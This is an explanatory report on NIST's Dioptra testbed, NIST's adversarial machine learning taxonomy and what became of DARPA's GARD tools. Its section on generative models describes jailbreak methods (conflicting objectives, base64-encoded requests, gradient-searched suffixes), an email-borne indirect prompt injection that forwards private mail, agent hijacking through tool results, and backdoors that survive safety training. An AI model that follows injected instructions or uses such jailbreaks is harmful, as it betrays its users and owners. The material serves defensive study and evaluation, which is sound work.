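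### How to repeat a run

Dioptra keeps snapshots, which are versions of an experiment, plugin, entry point or saved result at a particular time. Suppose the laboratory records a robust accuracy of 54% in March and adds a step to the entry point in April. Dioptra still has the March version, so the laboratory can repeat the original test by starting a new job with that snapshot and the original settings. It can select a particular version of a saved model in the same way.

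To run an older version of an entry point, the user has to specify its snapshot. According to NIST's *Experiments Client Methods*, a job that doesn't specify one will use the latest version. A careless user could therefore think they were repeating the March test while running the April one. Reattaching an entry point to an experiment also updates it to the latest version.

Snapshots are one part of what NIST calls provenance tracking, which records the history of each experiment and its inputs. If someone disputes the 54% figure, an auditor can look up the workflow and the value of ε that produced it. In an ordinary research project, this information may be spread over several scripts and one person's memory.

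A second laboratory needs more than the workflow to repeat an experiment exactly. NIST's examples of items with snapshots don't include datasets or the software inside a worker, so the laboratory should check separately that both match the originals. It should also use the same random numbers if the experiment uses any. Armory makes the data easier to check because its repository has checksums for its standard datasets. Dioptra can work with any dataset, so its developers could not have prepared checksums for all of them.

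### From 2021 to version 1.1.0

*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021; NIST record dated 14 June 2021) describes a testbed for evaluating the security of machine learning. Researchers could already swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences, which is still the platform's central idea.

DARPA publicly announced the GARD tools six months later, on 21 December 2021, so the announcement cannot have prompted NIST to build Dioptra. Dioptra's developers may still have learned from GARD's work earlier, because ART and APRICOT were already public.

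NIST told SC Media that open-source development began in 2022. That July, the NCCoE showed the testbed to a federal advisory board on information security and privacy. Harold Booth, the NIST computer scientist who presented it, stressed that users have to think about which metrics suit their deployment. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*, NIST recommended that users first state their assumptions about the threat and the deployment, then identify the relevant attacks, build experiments, and choose metrics for the most important risks. NIST also suggested asking whether the system needed machine learning at all.

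This advice leaves most of the test design to the user. In GARD, by contrast, a Government Evaluator designed the scenarios, and every defence team faced the same ones. An organisation that follows NIST's process may have a test that suits its own system well but that nobody else has run.

Version 1.0.0 followed on 26 July 2024, 270 days after President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI. The release responded to the order's requirement that NIST help with model testing. The order helps explain the timing, but the project began earlier, since NIST's testbed documentation was already three years old. A NIST spokesperson said the main additions since the trial version were the web interface, user accounts and provenance tracking. The trial version therefore lacked the records now used to trace and repeat a run.

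SC Media also reported that Dioptra worked best on Linux and macOS, and that experiments typically needed a lot of computing power. NIST had officially tested the architecture on an NVIDIA server with four graphics processors. The platform originally measured attacks on image classifiers, but users could adapt it to other applications such as speech recognition.

Installation has since become easier. An earlier edition of NIST's *Dioptra*, for version 1.0.1, instructed users to download the source code and build the containers themselves. By May 2026 NIST had published version 1.1.0, for which NIST's *Dioptra* gives commands to download ready-made containers. A developer uploaded the 1.0.1 package from a Mac, while an automated build system uploaded 1.1.0. This change is modest evidence of active maintenance, because teams rarely automate releases they don't expect to make. No later release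 was found.

The platform's stated purpose has also broadened. In 2021 it was a testbed for securing AI. The summary of version 1.0.1 was still written for machine learning security researchers, but the summary of 1.1.0 describes a platform for assessing "the trustworthy characteristics" of AI, which for NIST include safety, fairness and privacy as well as security. The current *Motivation* page presents adversarial attacks as a motivating example. In an earlier announcement for a Dioptra webinar, the NCCoE described security and resilience as the immediate focus but said that users could easily add measurements of other characteristics.

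Dioptra still lacks some features, most importantly access control, which would let an organisation decide who can see or change its material. NIST's July 2024 record for the platform and the description of version 1.1.0 both list these controls as "coming soon". Users have accounts, but they all belong to a single group called "public".

This is a minor inconvenience for a small research team but a serious problem for some of the uses NIST has in mind. NIST wants Dioptra to support buyers who test a model before purchase, independent auditors, and public challenges with many participants. A company may not want a competitor in the same challenge to see its model. For now, the safest solution is probably to give each organisation its own installation, but that makes it harder to share components.

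Dioptra also runs only Python code. Most machine learning researchers already work in Python, but a tester whose tool is written in another language would have to call it from a Python function.

### Does Dioptra use ART, Armory or APRICOT?

NIST's general descriptions of Dioptra do not mention any DARPA tool. ART, Armory and APRICOT do not appear in Booth and colleagues' 2021 summary, the package descriptions for versions 1.0.1 and 1.1.0, the *Motivation* page, or the menu of NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation*.

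These omissions prove little, because general descriptions rarely list the libraries a program uses, and the menu doesn't show the titles of its advanced tutorials. Better evidence would come from the source code's dependency files, which list the outside packages an installation needs, and its example plugins, which contain the attacks that NIST's developers supplied. Early releases of Dioptra may well have used ART for their attacks, but none of the descriptions confirms that any release, including the current one, uses it.

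ART would be easy to use in Dioptra. The "fast_gradient" task in the traffic-sign example could be a few lines of code that put the classifier in one of ART's wrappers, pass it to ART's version of the attack with the chosen ε, and return the altered photographs. NIST designed the plugin system partly so that users could import existing Python packages like this. Doing so would save users a lot of work and give them an implementation that many other researchers had already examined.

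An import from ART would not by itself show that NIST had received something from GARD, because the library is older than the programme. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM later donated the library to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. If NIST used an attack from the original version, such as the fast gradient method, it would have reused a public tool that DARPA later funded. If it used a feature that researchers added with GARD money, NIST would have received some of the programme's output, though without a formal handoff.

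Two Six Technologies built Armory for GARD, so if Dioptra imported Armory's code, that would be direct evidence that NIST had reused a product of the programme. APRICOT is an intermediate case, because it is uncertain whether GARD paid for the original photographs.

Similarities in design are a poor substitute for this evidence. Dioptra and Armory both use Docker containers, keep the description of a test in a text file, and let users swap models and attacks, but these are common ways to make computer experiments repeatable, and two teams could easily arrive at them separately. The testbeds also differ in ways that are hard to explain if NIST had started from Armory's code. Dioptra has a job queue, a web interface and a type system, and its basic unit is a single function, while Armory's is a complete scenario.

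In 2022 Nextgov reported that the testbed followed NIST's own 2019 taxonomy, which included the oracle attacks that DARPA had left out of GARD. NIST therefore also didn't take the testbed's range of attacks from GARD, whatever code its developers used.

### The MITRE connection

There is better evidence of a connection through people, or at least their employer. The July 2024 record for NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* lists 15 authors, 11 from MITRE and four from NIST. The first author, James Glasbrenner, is from MITRE, and the contact, Booth, is from NIST. An author list doesn't measure how much each person contributed, but Dioptra is clearly a joint effort by NIST and MITRE.

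MITRE had staff on both efforts, since it also made APRICOT and contributed to Armory. Nobody on the Dioptra list is from Two Six Technologies or IBM, and the list doesn't include David Slater or Lucas Cadalzo, the two authors named in Armory's repository. If Dioptra's developers brought any experience from GARD, it probably came through MITRE.

A shared employer is still weak evidence, because two teams in a large organisation may know little about each other's work. Job titles can also hide the connection. The NCCoE's webinar announcement called one speaker, Paul Rowe, a cybersecurity engineer at the NCCoE, which suggests that he works for NIST, but NIST's record of Dioptra's authors lists his employer as MITRE.

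Keith Manville of MITRE may be a more direct link, because he co-authored Dioptra and also seems to have co-authored APRICOT with eight others. No document shows whether he applied what he learned from APRICOT to Dioptra, and the 2021 documentation does not list him among its five authors.

Two of Dioptra's MITRE authors, Manville and Julian Sexton, also appear to have worked on NIST's draft taxonomy, Manville as a reviewer and Sexton as an author. NIST (2019) released the draft on 30 October 2019, before GARD's planned start that December. At least some of the people involved were therefore probably working on NIST's project before the DARPA programme began, and they could have carried ideas from NIST to DARPA as well as from DARPA to NIST.

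Four of the five people credited on the 2021 testbed documentation (Sexton, Booth, Glasbrenner and Howard Huang) were also credited on the platform in 2024. This continuity makes it more likely that somebody at NIST still understands the older parts of the code.

### Armory and Dioptra side by side

The most important difference between the testbeds is how much of an evaluation is set up for users in advance. Armory's users start from a scenario someone else has specified. According to uithub's file list, they also get ready-made metrics for task performance, the size of an attacker's changes, and the effects of poisoning. Ecosyste.ms lists another package from Two Six, armory-library, which the company describes as a library for evaluating robustness.

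Dioptra's documentation explains how to build a test but doesn't prescribe one. NIST suggests adversarial testing of vision or audio models as possible experiments, without defining the attacker's limits or a passing score. Users can therefore study questions that Armory's developers never considered, such as fairness. But two Dioptra users have no more reason to choose the same test than two researchers who write their own scripts.

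| | Armory | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluate defences against adversarial attacks, originally for GARD | Run and track tests of AI models, including their security |
| Unit of evaluation | A scenario with a configuration file | A job, which runs an entry point made of Python tasks |
| Built-in scenarios | Many, covering images, sound, video and poisoning | No standard set in NIST's descriptions; users compose their own |
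| Fixed metrics | A ready-made set, including accuracy and size of the attacker's changes | None prescribed; users record any number their tasks calculate |
| User interface | Command line, with a notebook for interactive use | Web interface, Python client and API |
| Maintainer | Two Six Technologies | NIST, with MITRE staff among the developers |

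## Where do the categories in NIST's adversarial machine learning reports come from?

NIST's categories come mainly from academic surveys of the field. In 2019 a small team from NIST and MITRE condensed those surveys into a draft, and by 2025 a different team had reorganised it and added attacks on generative models. DARPA may have paid for some of the research the two teams cite, but neither team credits DARPA's GARD programme with any of the categories.

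### The 2019 draft

The series began in October 2019 with a draft of NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote it to give the field a common language. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and her four co-authors worked for MITRE at the NCCoE. Ten other people from MITRE and three academics reviewed the draft.

The team drew the categories from existing surveys of the field. It searched for surveys by keyword, reviewed more than a dozen, and picked out the most common themes and terms. Five surveys from 2018 were the main sources. One covers computer vision, another traces the history of research on vision and cybersecurity, and three catalogue attacks and defences for any application. The surveys overlap a lot and often cite the same papers, so their agreement on a category is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent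 surveys would be.

The draft's glossary has 104 terms, nearly all with references. Of these terms, 90 cite at least one of the five main surveys, and 40 cite the one by Nicolas Papernot and three colleagues. The definition of a threat model, for instance, cites three of the surveys. Where definitions varied, Tabassi and colleagues favoured those that were recent, general and widely used. They also warned that their references don't assign credit for originating a term. The references therefore show where NIST found its terms, but the terms may be older than the surveys.

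NIST's own contribution was to arrange the categories. In NIST's general guidance on risk, an assessor identifies threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. Tabassi and colleagues matched these to attacks, defences and consequences, the three branches of their taxonomy. They sorted attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. The target is the part of the system under attack, such as the physical scene in front of a camera, the digital image or the model itself. They divided defences into those that protect training and those that protect the model in use.

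Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of what the attacker intends. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two in their draft because the outcome also depends on the defence. Suppose an attacker wants a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the defence smooths the image first, the model may still read "stop", but with less confidence. The attacker intended what the draft calls source-target misclassification but achieved only confidence reduction. The draft presents this separation as a contribution to the field.

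None of this could have come from GARD's results, because DARPA didn't plan to start the programme until that December. NIST could have known about DARPA's call for proposals, but the draft doesn't mention DARPA. Both agencies wrote about evasion, poisoning and threat models in 2019, most likely because they were reading the same public research.

### What changed by 2025

NIST took comments on the draft until 16 December 2019 but never issued a final version. On 8 March 2023 it withdrew the draft and replaced it with a new one, numbered AI 100-2. By then the NCCoE had built a testbed around the 2019 categories. NIST published a final edition of AI 100-2 in January 2024 and a revision in March 2025.

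The 2025 edition has six authors, none of whom is from MITRE or was among the five authors in 2019. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University. Two others are from Cisco, one is from the UK AI Security Institute, and one is from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. None of the six authors is from an organisation that DARPA named in its 2021 announcement of the GARD tools.

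| | 2019 draft | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' institutions | NIST and MITRE | NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute |
| First division | Attacks, defences and consequences | Predictive AI and generative AI |
| How attacks are sorted | By target, technique and attacker's knowledge | By stage of the model's life, and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge |
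| Main types of attack | Data access, poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks | For predictive AI: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI: supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection |
| Defences | A separate branch | Listed with each type of attack |
| Consequences | A separate branch | Part of the attacker's goal |

The last row shows that the 2019 team's separation of consequences from intentions did not last. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the property the attacker wants to violate, much as the earlier surveys had done. Their three goals for attacks on predictive AI, which are a loss of availability, integrity or privacy, do resemble the 2019 list of consequences.

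The 2025 edition also uses privacy as the broad category, where the 2019 edition used confidentiality. In 2019 a privacy violation was a confidentiality violation in which the attacker obtains personal information. In the 2025 edition, privacy includes the theft of a model's parameters, even if nobody's personal data is involved. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity more often uses the term "confidentiality", but they follow researchers in adversarial machine learning, who tend to use "privacy".

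Some definitions changed enough to affect what counts as an attack. In 2019 an adversarial example had to contain a small change, deliberately chosen to do the most damage. A bright patch ten inches wide or a phishing page with a cropped image hardly fits that definition. Vassilev and colleagues write that the change is "often" minimal, so both can qualify. DARPA had complained in 2019 that researchers concentrated too much on tiny pixel changes. The broader definition is consistent with that complaint, but real attacks would have been reason enough to adopt it.

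The definition of membership inference became narrower between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 text describes it as finding out whether data points come from the same distribution as the training data, although the glossary also includes finding out whether a record was in the training set. In the 2025 edition, the attacker has to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The earlier definition covers findings that reveal little about individuals. If a hospital trains a model on the records of half its patients, the other half's records come from the same distribution, but an attacker who establishes this has learned little about any of those patients.

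At least one change looks like a mistake. The 2019 draft describes a defence called "Reject on Negative Impact", which removes training examples that make the model less accurate. The same defence appears in the 2025 edition as "Region of Non-Interest". The initials match, but a reader who searches for the older name could miss the defence.

### Generative models and agents

Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a traffic-sign classifier does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The 2019 draft mentions generative models only as tools for creating attacks, training data or defences, while the 2025 edition has a separate taxonomy of attacks on generative models.

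Some older categories still apply. An attacker can poison training data, for example by buying a lapsed web domain that a public dataset links to and changing its content. Attackers can also publish a poisoned model for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by the next developer and additional safety training.

The taxonomy for generative AI adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse. The attacker tries to get past restrictions set by the system's owner, for instance to obtain instructions for something harmful. Misuse doesn't fit easily under integrity, because the model may answer the question well.

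In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack designed to defeat the model's restrictions. One approach puts two of the model's objectives in conflict, for example by instructing it to start every answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Another puts the request in a form that the safety training did not cover, such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model may have learned to decode base64 from its general training data without learning to refuse requests written in it.

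Other jailbreaks resemble the older attacks on images. The attacker uses gradients to search for a string of text that, when added to the prompt, makes the model comply with a request. A string that works on an openly available model may also work on a closed one, just as an image made to fool one classifier may fool another. In these cases the method passed from predictive to generative AI through published research.

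In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. An email might contain instructions for a model built into the recipient's mail program to forward private messages and then send the same malicious email to every contact. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the decades-old flaw that lets attackers insert database commands into a web form.

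The consequences can be worse for agents, which are systems that let a model use tools. The software prompts the model, carries out the action the model selects, and adds the result to the next prompt. Hostile text in a result can therefore influence the next action, and may let an attacker run code or steal data. The 2025 edition devotes only two paragraphs to agent security and describes research on it as being in its early stages.

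GARD is an unlikely source for any of these categories because DARPA designed the programme for images, video, audio and other sensor data, and the 2019 plan predates the widespread use of chatbots.

### How each edition classifies a printed patch

Suppose an attacker prints a patch and sticks it to a car so that an object detector misses the car. The attacker has full access to the detector and used gradients to design the patch in many small steps.

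| | 2019 draft | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Supervised learning | Predictive AI |
| Where or when the attack happens | Physical domain, while the model is in use | Deployment stage |
| What the attacker can change | Not a separate question | The input ("testing data control") |
| Technique | Evasion, gradient-based, iterative | Evasion |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box |
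| Result or goal | Integrity violation, probably confidence reduction | Integrity violation |
| Identifier | None | NISTAML.022 |

The result is the hardest part to classify under the 2019 scheme. The scheme's four types of integrity violation are a loss of confidence and three kinds of wrong label, but a detector that misses a car has given it no label. Confidence reduction fits best, because detectors usually output a detection only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold. The categories were evidently written with classifiers in mind, and Tabassi and colleagues observed that most research had focused on classifying images.

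The 2025 scheme avoids this difficulty by classifying the goal more broadly, but its identifier doesn't show whether a patch was physical or digital. Vassilev and colleagues discuss physical attacks in the text, yet a printed patch and an invisible change to a digital image are both NISTAML.022. Physical and digital attacks can give very different results. In APRICOT's tests, patches made detectors detect the attacker's chosen object much less often when photographed than when pasted in digitally, although the digital patches were also larger. If a laboratory gave only the identifier with its result, readers couldn't tell which test it had run.

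The classification also depends on which model processes images of the object. If the attacker puts up a sign with written instructions and an agent that can read images follows them, the attack would probably count as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under the 2025 scheme.

### Looking for GARD in the 2025 edition

The text of the 2025 edition does not name GARD, Armory, ART or APRICOT. It mentions DARPA once, crediting it and NIST with jointly creating TrojAI, a project to detect hidden backdoors in models. Naming DARPA may be a mistake, because TrojAI is generally known as a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The bibliography also lists DARPA's announcement of its AI Cyber Challenge, which Vassilev and colleagues cite for tools that find software vulnerabilities. Neither TrojAI nor the AI Cyber Challenge was part of GARD.

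The GARD tools are also missing from passages where they would have been relevant. Vassilev and colleagues name two public libraries for membership inference attacks, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter, but not ART, which can also run inference attacks. For physical attacks, they describe printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, the stickers on road signs, and ShapeShifter, but do not cite Braunegg and colleagues' paper on APRICOT. When they call for better benchmarks, they cite RobustBench, an academic project, as a promising development.

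These omissions don't rule out a less direct influence. DARPA funds university researchers, and NIST's authors could cite their papers without knowing or caring who paid for the work. Publication dates help narrow down which citations could reflect this influence. The chapters on evasion and poisoning cite 40 of the first 110 works in the bibliography, which run from Abadi to Dinur. Of those 40, 26 date from before 2020, so GARD almost certainly did not fund them. The other 14 date from 2020 or later, but at least two had already circulated as preprints in September 2019.

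The 110 works make up about a quarter of the bibliography, and prolific authors near the start of the alphabet, such as Battista Biggio and Nicholas Carlini, wrote a large share of them. The proportions could differ in the rest. A late date doesn't show that GARD funded a paper. Only the paper's acknowledgements could show that, and even then the support might have gone to one of several authors or to a different part of their work.

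The basic categories are too old to have come from GARD. Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion attacks to 1988 and 2004, and the first known poisoning attack to 2006. DARPA excluded privacy attacks from GARD. The programme could therefore have contributed particular attacks and defences to the sections on evasion and poisoning, but it is very unlikely to be the source of the categories.

The evidence is much clearer for another source, the authors' own research. Vassilev and colleagues write that they drew on the literature, conversations with experts and their own work. Ten of the first 110 works in the bibliography have at least one of the six as an author, and Oprea co-wrote seven of those. One of her seven, a survey of poisoning attacks led by Antonio Emanuele Cinà, inspired the report's classification of poisoning. Biggio co-wrote both that survey and one of the five main sources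 for the 2019 draft, so part of the continuity between the two editions comes from academic researchers outside NIST.

This is a normal way to write a technical report, and people who study poisoning are well placed to classify it. But it also gives the authors considerable influence over what the report covers. They counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021, far more than any report could discuss, so work they already knew was more likely to be included.

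The report uses real incidents mostly as illustrations. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion. Several of their other examples come from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so MITRE still contributes to the report, though no longer as an author.

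### The limits of defences

GARD's programme manager had likened the field to cryptography, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, whereas the machine learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proofs. Most defences are used because they have worked so far, and a new attack may defeat them.

Three kinds of defence against evasion have held up best:

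- **Adversarial training** adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive because the developer has to keep generating new attacks during training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- **Randomised smoothing** classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but usually only for some of the test inputs. A large, bright patch may well exceed that size.
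- **Formal verification** uses mathematical methods to prove that a network's output will stay the same for a defined range of inputs. It requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks, and supports only some of the operations they use.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly, so detecting attacks is no easier than resisting them.

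Defences against poisoning often depend on assumptions about the attacker. One type tries to reconstruct the trigger that activates a backdoor, but it generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Newer triggers change position or vary with the image. Another type trains a second model to recognise poisoned models, which can mean training thousands of example models first. Researchers have shown that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, if every photograph of a boat in the training set contains water, a model may learn to associate water with boats, and nobody could tell from the data alone whether an attacker had planted that association.

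According to one theoretical result, if a generative model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Safety training that makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them therefore leaves the model open to attack. The training may still be worthwhile in practice, because the result doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt.

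Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. For example, a developer could use one model to read untrusted web pages and another, with different permissions, to handle private data. They still consider testing before release worthwhile, because it can block many methods of attack and make an attack too difficult for some attackers. But they warn that organisations may also need other safeguards when the stakes are high. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, since this depends on the application.

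They also want researchers to evaluate a defence's costs together with its benefits. Suppose three defences give these results:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40% |
| B | 85% | 55% |
| C | 83% | 50% |

B is better than C on both measures, so these figures give no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how likely an attack is and how serious an ordinary mistake is. Economists call A and B Pareto optimal because no available option beats either of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues propose plotting defences in this way. B would rank first on the two main scores that DARPA proposed for GARD in 2019, because those scores leave out how well a defended model performs when nobody is attacking it. If NIST had taken its approach to evaluation from GARD, the scores would have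 been an obvious topic to cover, but the text doesn't mention them.

### Later use of the taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to inform other standards and future guides. The identifiers should help, because an auditor or a software tool can refer to NISTAML.022 without copying a definition. They still need some work, though, because the index omits two that the text uses, NISTAML.016 for indirect prompt injections that stop a system from working properly and NISTAML.017 for those that keep it busy with slow tasks.

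In April 2025 NIST uploaded a corrected copy of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, with updated author affiliations. That June it reported an error on the first page of the index and said it would address the error in a future update or revision. NIST's web page for the report lists no newer edition.

The same page has an empty field for control families, the groups into which NIST sorts the safeguards in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. An organisation that already uses the catalogue therefore has to decide for itself which safeguards apply to each attack. NIST's control overlays for AI, which adapt the catalogue to AI systems, would be a natural place to match safeguards to attacks.

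The documentation for Dioptra, NIST's testbed, still uses the withdrawn draft's term "oracle attacks". These are largely the same as the privacy attacks in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

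## Which organisations took over the DARPA tools when the programme ended?

GARD's testing software passed to a Defense Department programme and to the companies that had built it. DARPA has publicly named only one government recipient, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. No record of a handover to NIST was found.

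### The transfer to the CDAO

Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said on 27 March 2024 that DARPA had provided some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the CDAO. He was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, which published the transcript as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He did not specify which tools and capabilities DARPA had provided, or when.

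Turek called the CDAO a "natural transition partner" because it can share tools across the whole Defense Department. DARPA had already given the CDAO's predecessor the algorithms from Media Forensics, a programme on detecting manipulated images and video. For GARD, Turek said, DARPA released open-source tools to everyone and also gave them to the CDAO, which could adapt them for military use. NIST could have used the public release without any arrangement with DARPA.

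DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that budget documents also described plans to move GARD's capabilities to other Defense Department components in fiscal year 2024, when the programme would wind down. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD that year and nothing for 2025. Neither Turek's remarks on GARD nor DefenseScoop's account of the budget plans mentions NIST, which is not part of the Defense Department.

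In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the testing of weapons and equipment in realistic conditions, posted a summary of GARD on its website and named DARPA as the sponsor. But the summary doesn't show that the office used the tools.

### JATIC and its interface standard

Turek's statement is rather vague. The software is better evidence, and it points to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme.

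*CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a software company that works on JATIC, describes military AI testing as fragmented, because each programme develops its own tools and few of them are sure to work together. JATIC is supposed to fix this. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes it as a suite of interoperable software for testing AI models. Kitware contributes one toolkit that helps explain a model's outputs and another for natural robustness, which usually means how well a model handles ordinary changes such as bad weather. JATIC's users can therefore test more than resistance to deliberate attack.

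*DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported that the CDAO asked companies on 21 November 2022 for prototypes of image classification and object detection technology. The CDAO already had a testing programme, JATIC, that GARD's contractors could join. It did not create JATIC to maintain what GARD left behind, because GARD was still running at the time.

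JATIC's tools work together through MAITE, a Python library that HEART's *Glossary* describes as a set of common types and protocols for testing supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. A protocol lists what an object must be able to do. For example, a model might have to accept a batch of images and return a prediction for each one. If one company supplies an object detector, another supplies photographs of vehicles, and a third supplies an attack, a tester can combine them without writing code to translate between them, as long as all three follow the MAITE protocols.

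MAITE uses structural types, so an object qualifies if it has the required parts, whatever its author called it. This makes it easier to combine tools from companies that haven't coordinated with each other, but it protects less against mix-ups than Dioptra's named types do.

### What HEART adds to ART

JATIC's tool for adversarial attacks is the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). IBM created it with the JATIC programme for uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a conference presentation page.

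HEART contains a selection of ART's attacks, which its developers chose based on whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make to the input, and how much the attacker must know about the model. One attack searches for a beam of light that would disrupt a camera the way a laser pointer does. A tester who wants to know whether someone could hide a vehicle from a drone needs attacks like this more than invisible changes to pixels, which would require access to the digital image.

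IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* divides the code into three modules. One wraps the model so that attacks can use it, another generates the altered inputs, and the third calculates the scores. The developers also added several things that a research library can do without. HEART follows the MAITE protocols, records metadata to help users check the quality of a test, and comes with guides, worked examples and a graphical application for people who don't want to write much code.

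HEART's glossary also defines "attack failure", in which an attack runs to the end but performs badly, for instance because the tester allowed too few steps. The glossary makes testers responsible for checking for this. Google's exercises for GARD taught the same check, using defences already known to be broken. HEART's developers may have learned it from GARD, but the problem was familiar throughout the field.

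Version 0.4.0 of HEART updated it to match version 0.5.0 of MAITE, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *heart-library*. It also added a black-box patch attack and mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. The newest release found is 0.5.0, listed in the package directory entry *heart-library*. Developers often use version numbers below 1.0 for software whose interface may still change, so an organisation that builds a test around HEART should record which versions of HEART and MAITE it used.

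HEART is good evidence that the CDAO's programme adopted ART, but weaker evidence of a transfer from GARD, because ART is older than GARD and HEART's documentation does not mention GARD.

### Armory and its replacement

The link is much clearer for Armory. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes the company's new Python library as the successor to the testbed it built for GARD. The paper acknowledges two contracts, one from DARPA and one from the US Army for JATIC, so the same company continued the work with money from both programmes.

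The handover probably began before GARD ended. The "23" in the Army contract's number is the fiscal year, as is standard in federal contract numbers, and Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* dates the release of one early version to 25 October 2023. Turek spoke about the transfer five months later.

Two Six also renamed the original to GARD-Armory and put a notice at the top of its repository. According to the copy in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, only teams in the GARD programme should use it, and everyone else should switch to armory-library. The MIT licence still lets anyone use the old code, so the notice is more advice than legal restriction. DARPA wanted a testbed for other organisations, but the developers now tell those organisations not to use the original.

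The replacement, armory-library, is easier to install than the original, and users can import it into their own Python programs. The original launched a Docker container from a configuration file. Armory-library runs a model on normal data, then on attacked data, and then on attacked data with a defence in place. It takes its attacks from ART and saves the results with MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments.

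Armory-library also covers less than the original. It specialises in evasion attacks, and Two Six has listed poisoning, which the original included, as a plan for future releases. The new library contains no sample code, which Two Six publishes separately. The library's description mentions image classification and object detection, the same two tasks the CDAO asked companies to address in 2022. JATIC's needs may therefore have determined which parts of Armory were kept.

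Without the original's ready-made scenarios, users have to design their own evaluations, as they do in Dioptra. This makes their results harder to compare.

| | Original Armory | armory-library |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 45 on GitHub | 12 on PyPI, Python's public package index |
| Last change to the code | Before June 2024 | About July 2025 |
| Stars | 183 | 18 |
| Forks | 66 | 5 |
| Downloads from PyPI in a month | 227 | 61 |

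Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, collected most of these figures around September 2025. On GitHub, a star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that someone can modify. The figures show that development moved to the replacement. In the most recent year that Ecosyste.ms counted, three people made 73 commits (recorded changes to the code) to the replacement, while the original had none.

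These figures are much weaker evidence of use. The abandoned testbed had nearly four times as many downloads as the library that replaced it, although GARD had ended and few people were expected to be using the testbed. Some of those downloads may have come from people following old instructions, and others from automated systems that copy or reinstall packages. Stars also favour older projects because people rarely remove them, and a star may mean only that someone thought the project looked interesting.

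Download figures can also understate use. A military laboratory may copy the library once to an internal network and install it on a hundred machines, which would add only one download to the public count. The figure of 61 downloads a month therefore doesn't show how much the Defense Department uses armory-library, and a figure of 6,000 wouldn't either. A published test by an organisation with no part in GARD or JATIC would be better evidence.

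The dependency list that Ecosyste.ms recorded for Armory-library requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART. Requiring a single version helps laboratories reproduce each other's results, because an attack can change slightly between releases. But users don't receive later attacks or corrections until Two Six updates the requirement, and ART had reached version 1.20.1 by July 2025.

### Who looks after ART?

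IBM donated ART in 2020, early in the GARD programme, to the Linux Foundation's organisation for AI projects, now called LF AI & Data. IBM Research published version 1.4 a year after version 1.0, which had extended the library from neural networks to other kinds of model and from images to other data such as tables. IBM was therefore developing ART for businesses as well as for the problems that interested DARPA.

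The foundation hosts ART, but IBM Research states that its own team leads the development. HEART's documentation describes ART as a library "maintained by Linux Foundation AI and Data Foundation". Both descriptions can be true if the foundation provides the legal home and IBM's engineers do most of the development work. In that case, ART would still depend heavily on IBM's willingness to pay them. No list of the people who maintained ART in 2025 and 2026 was found.

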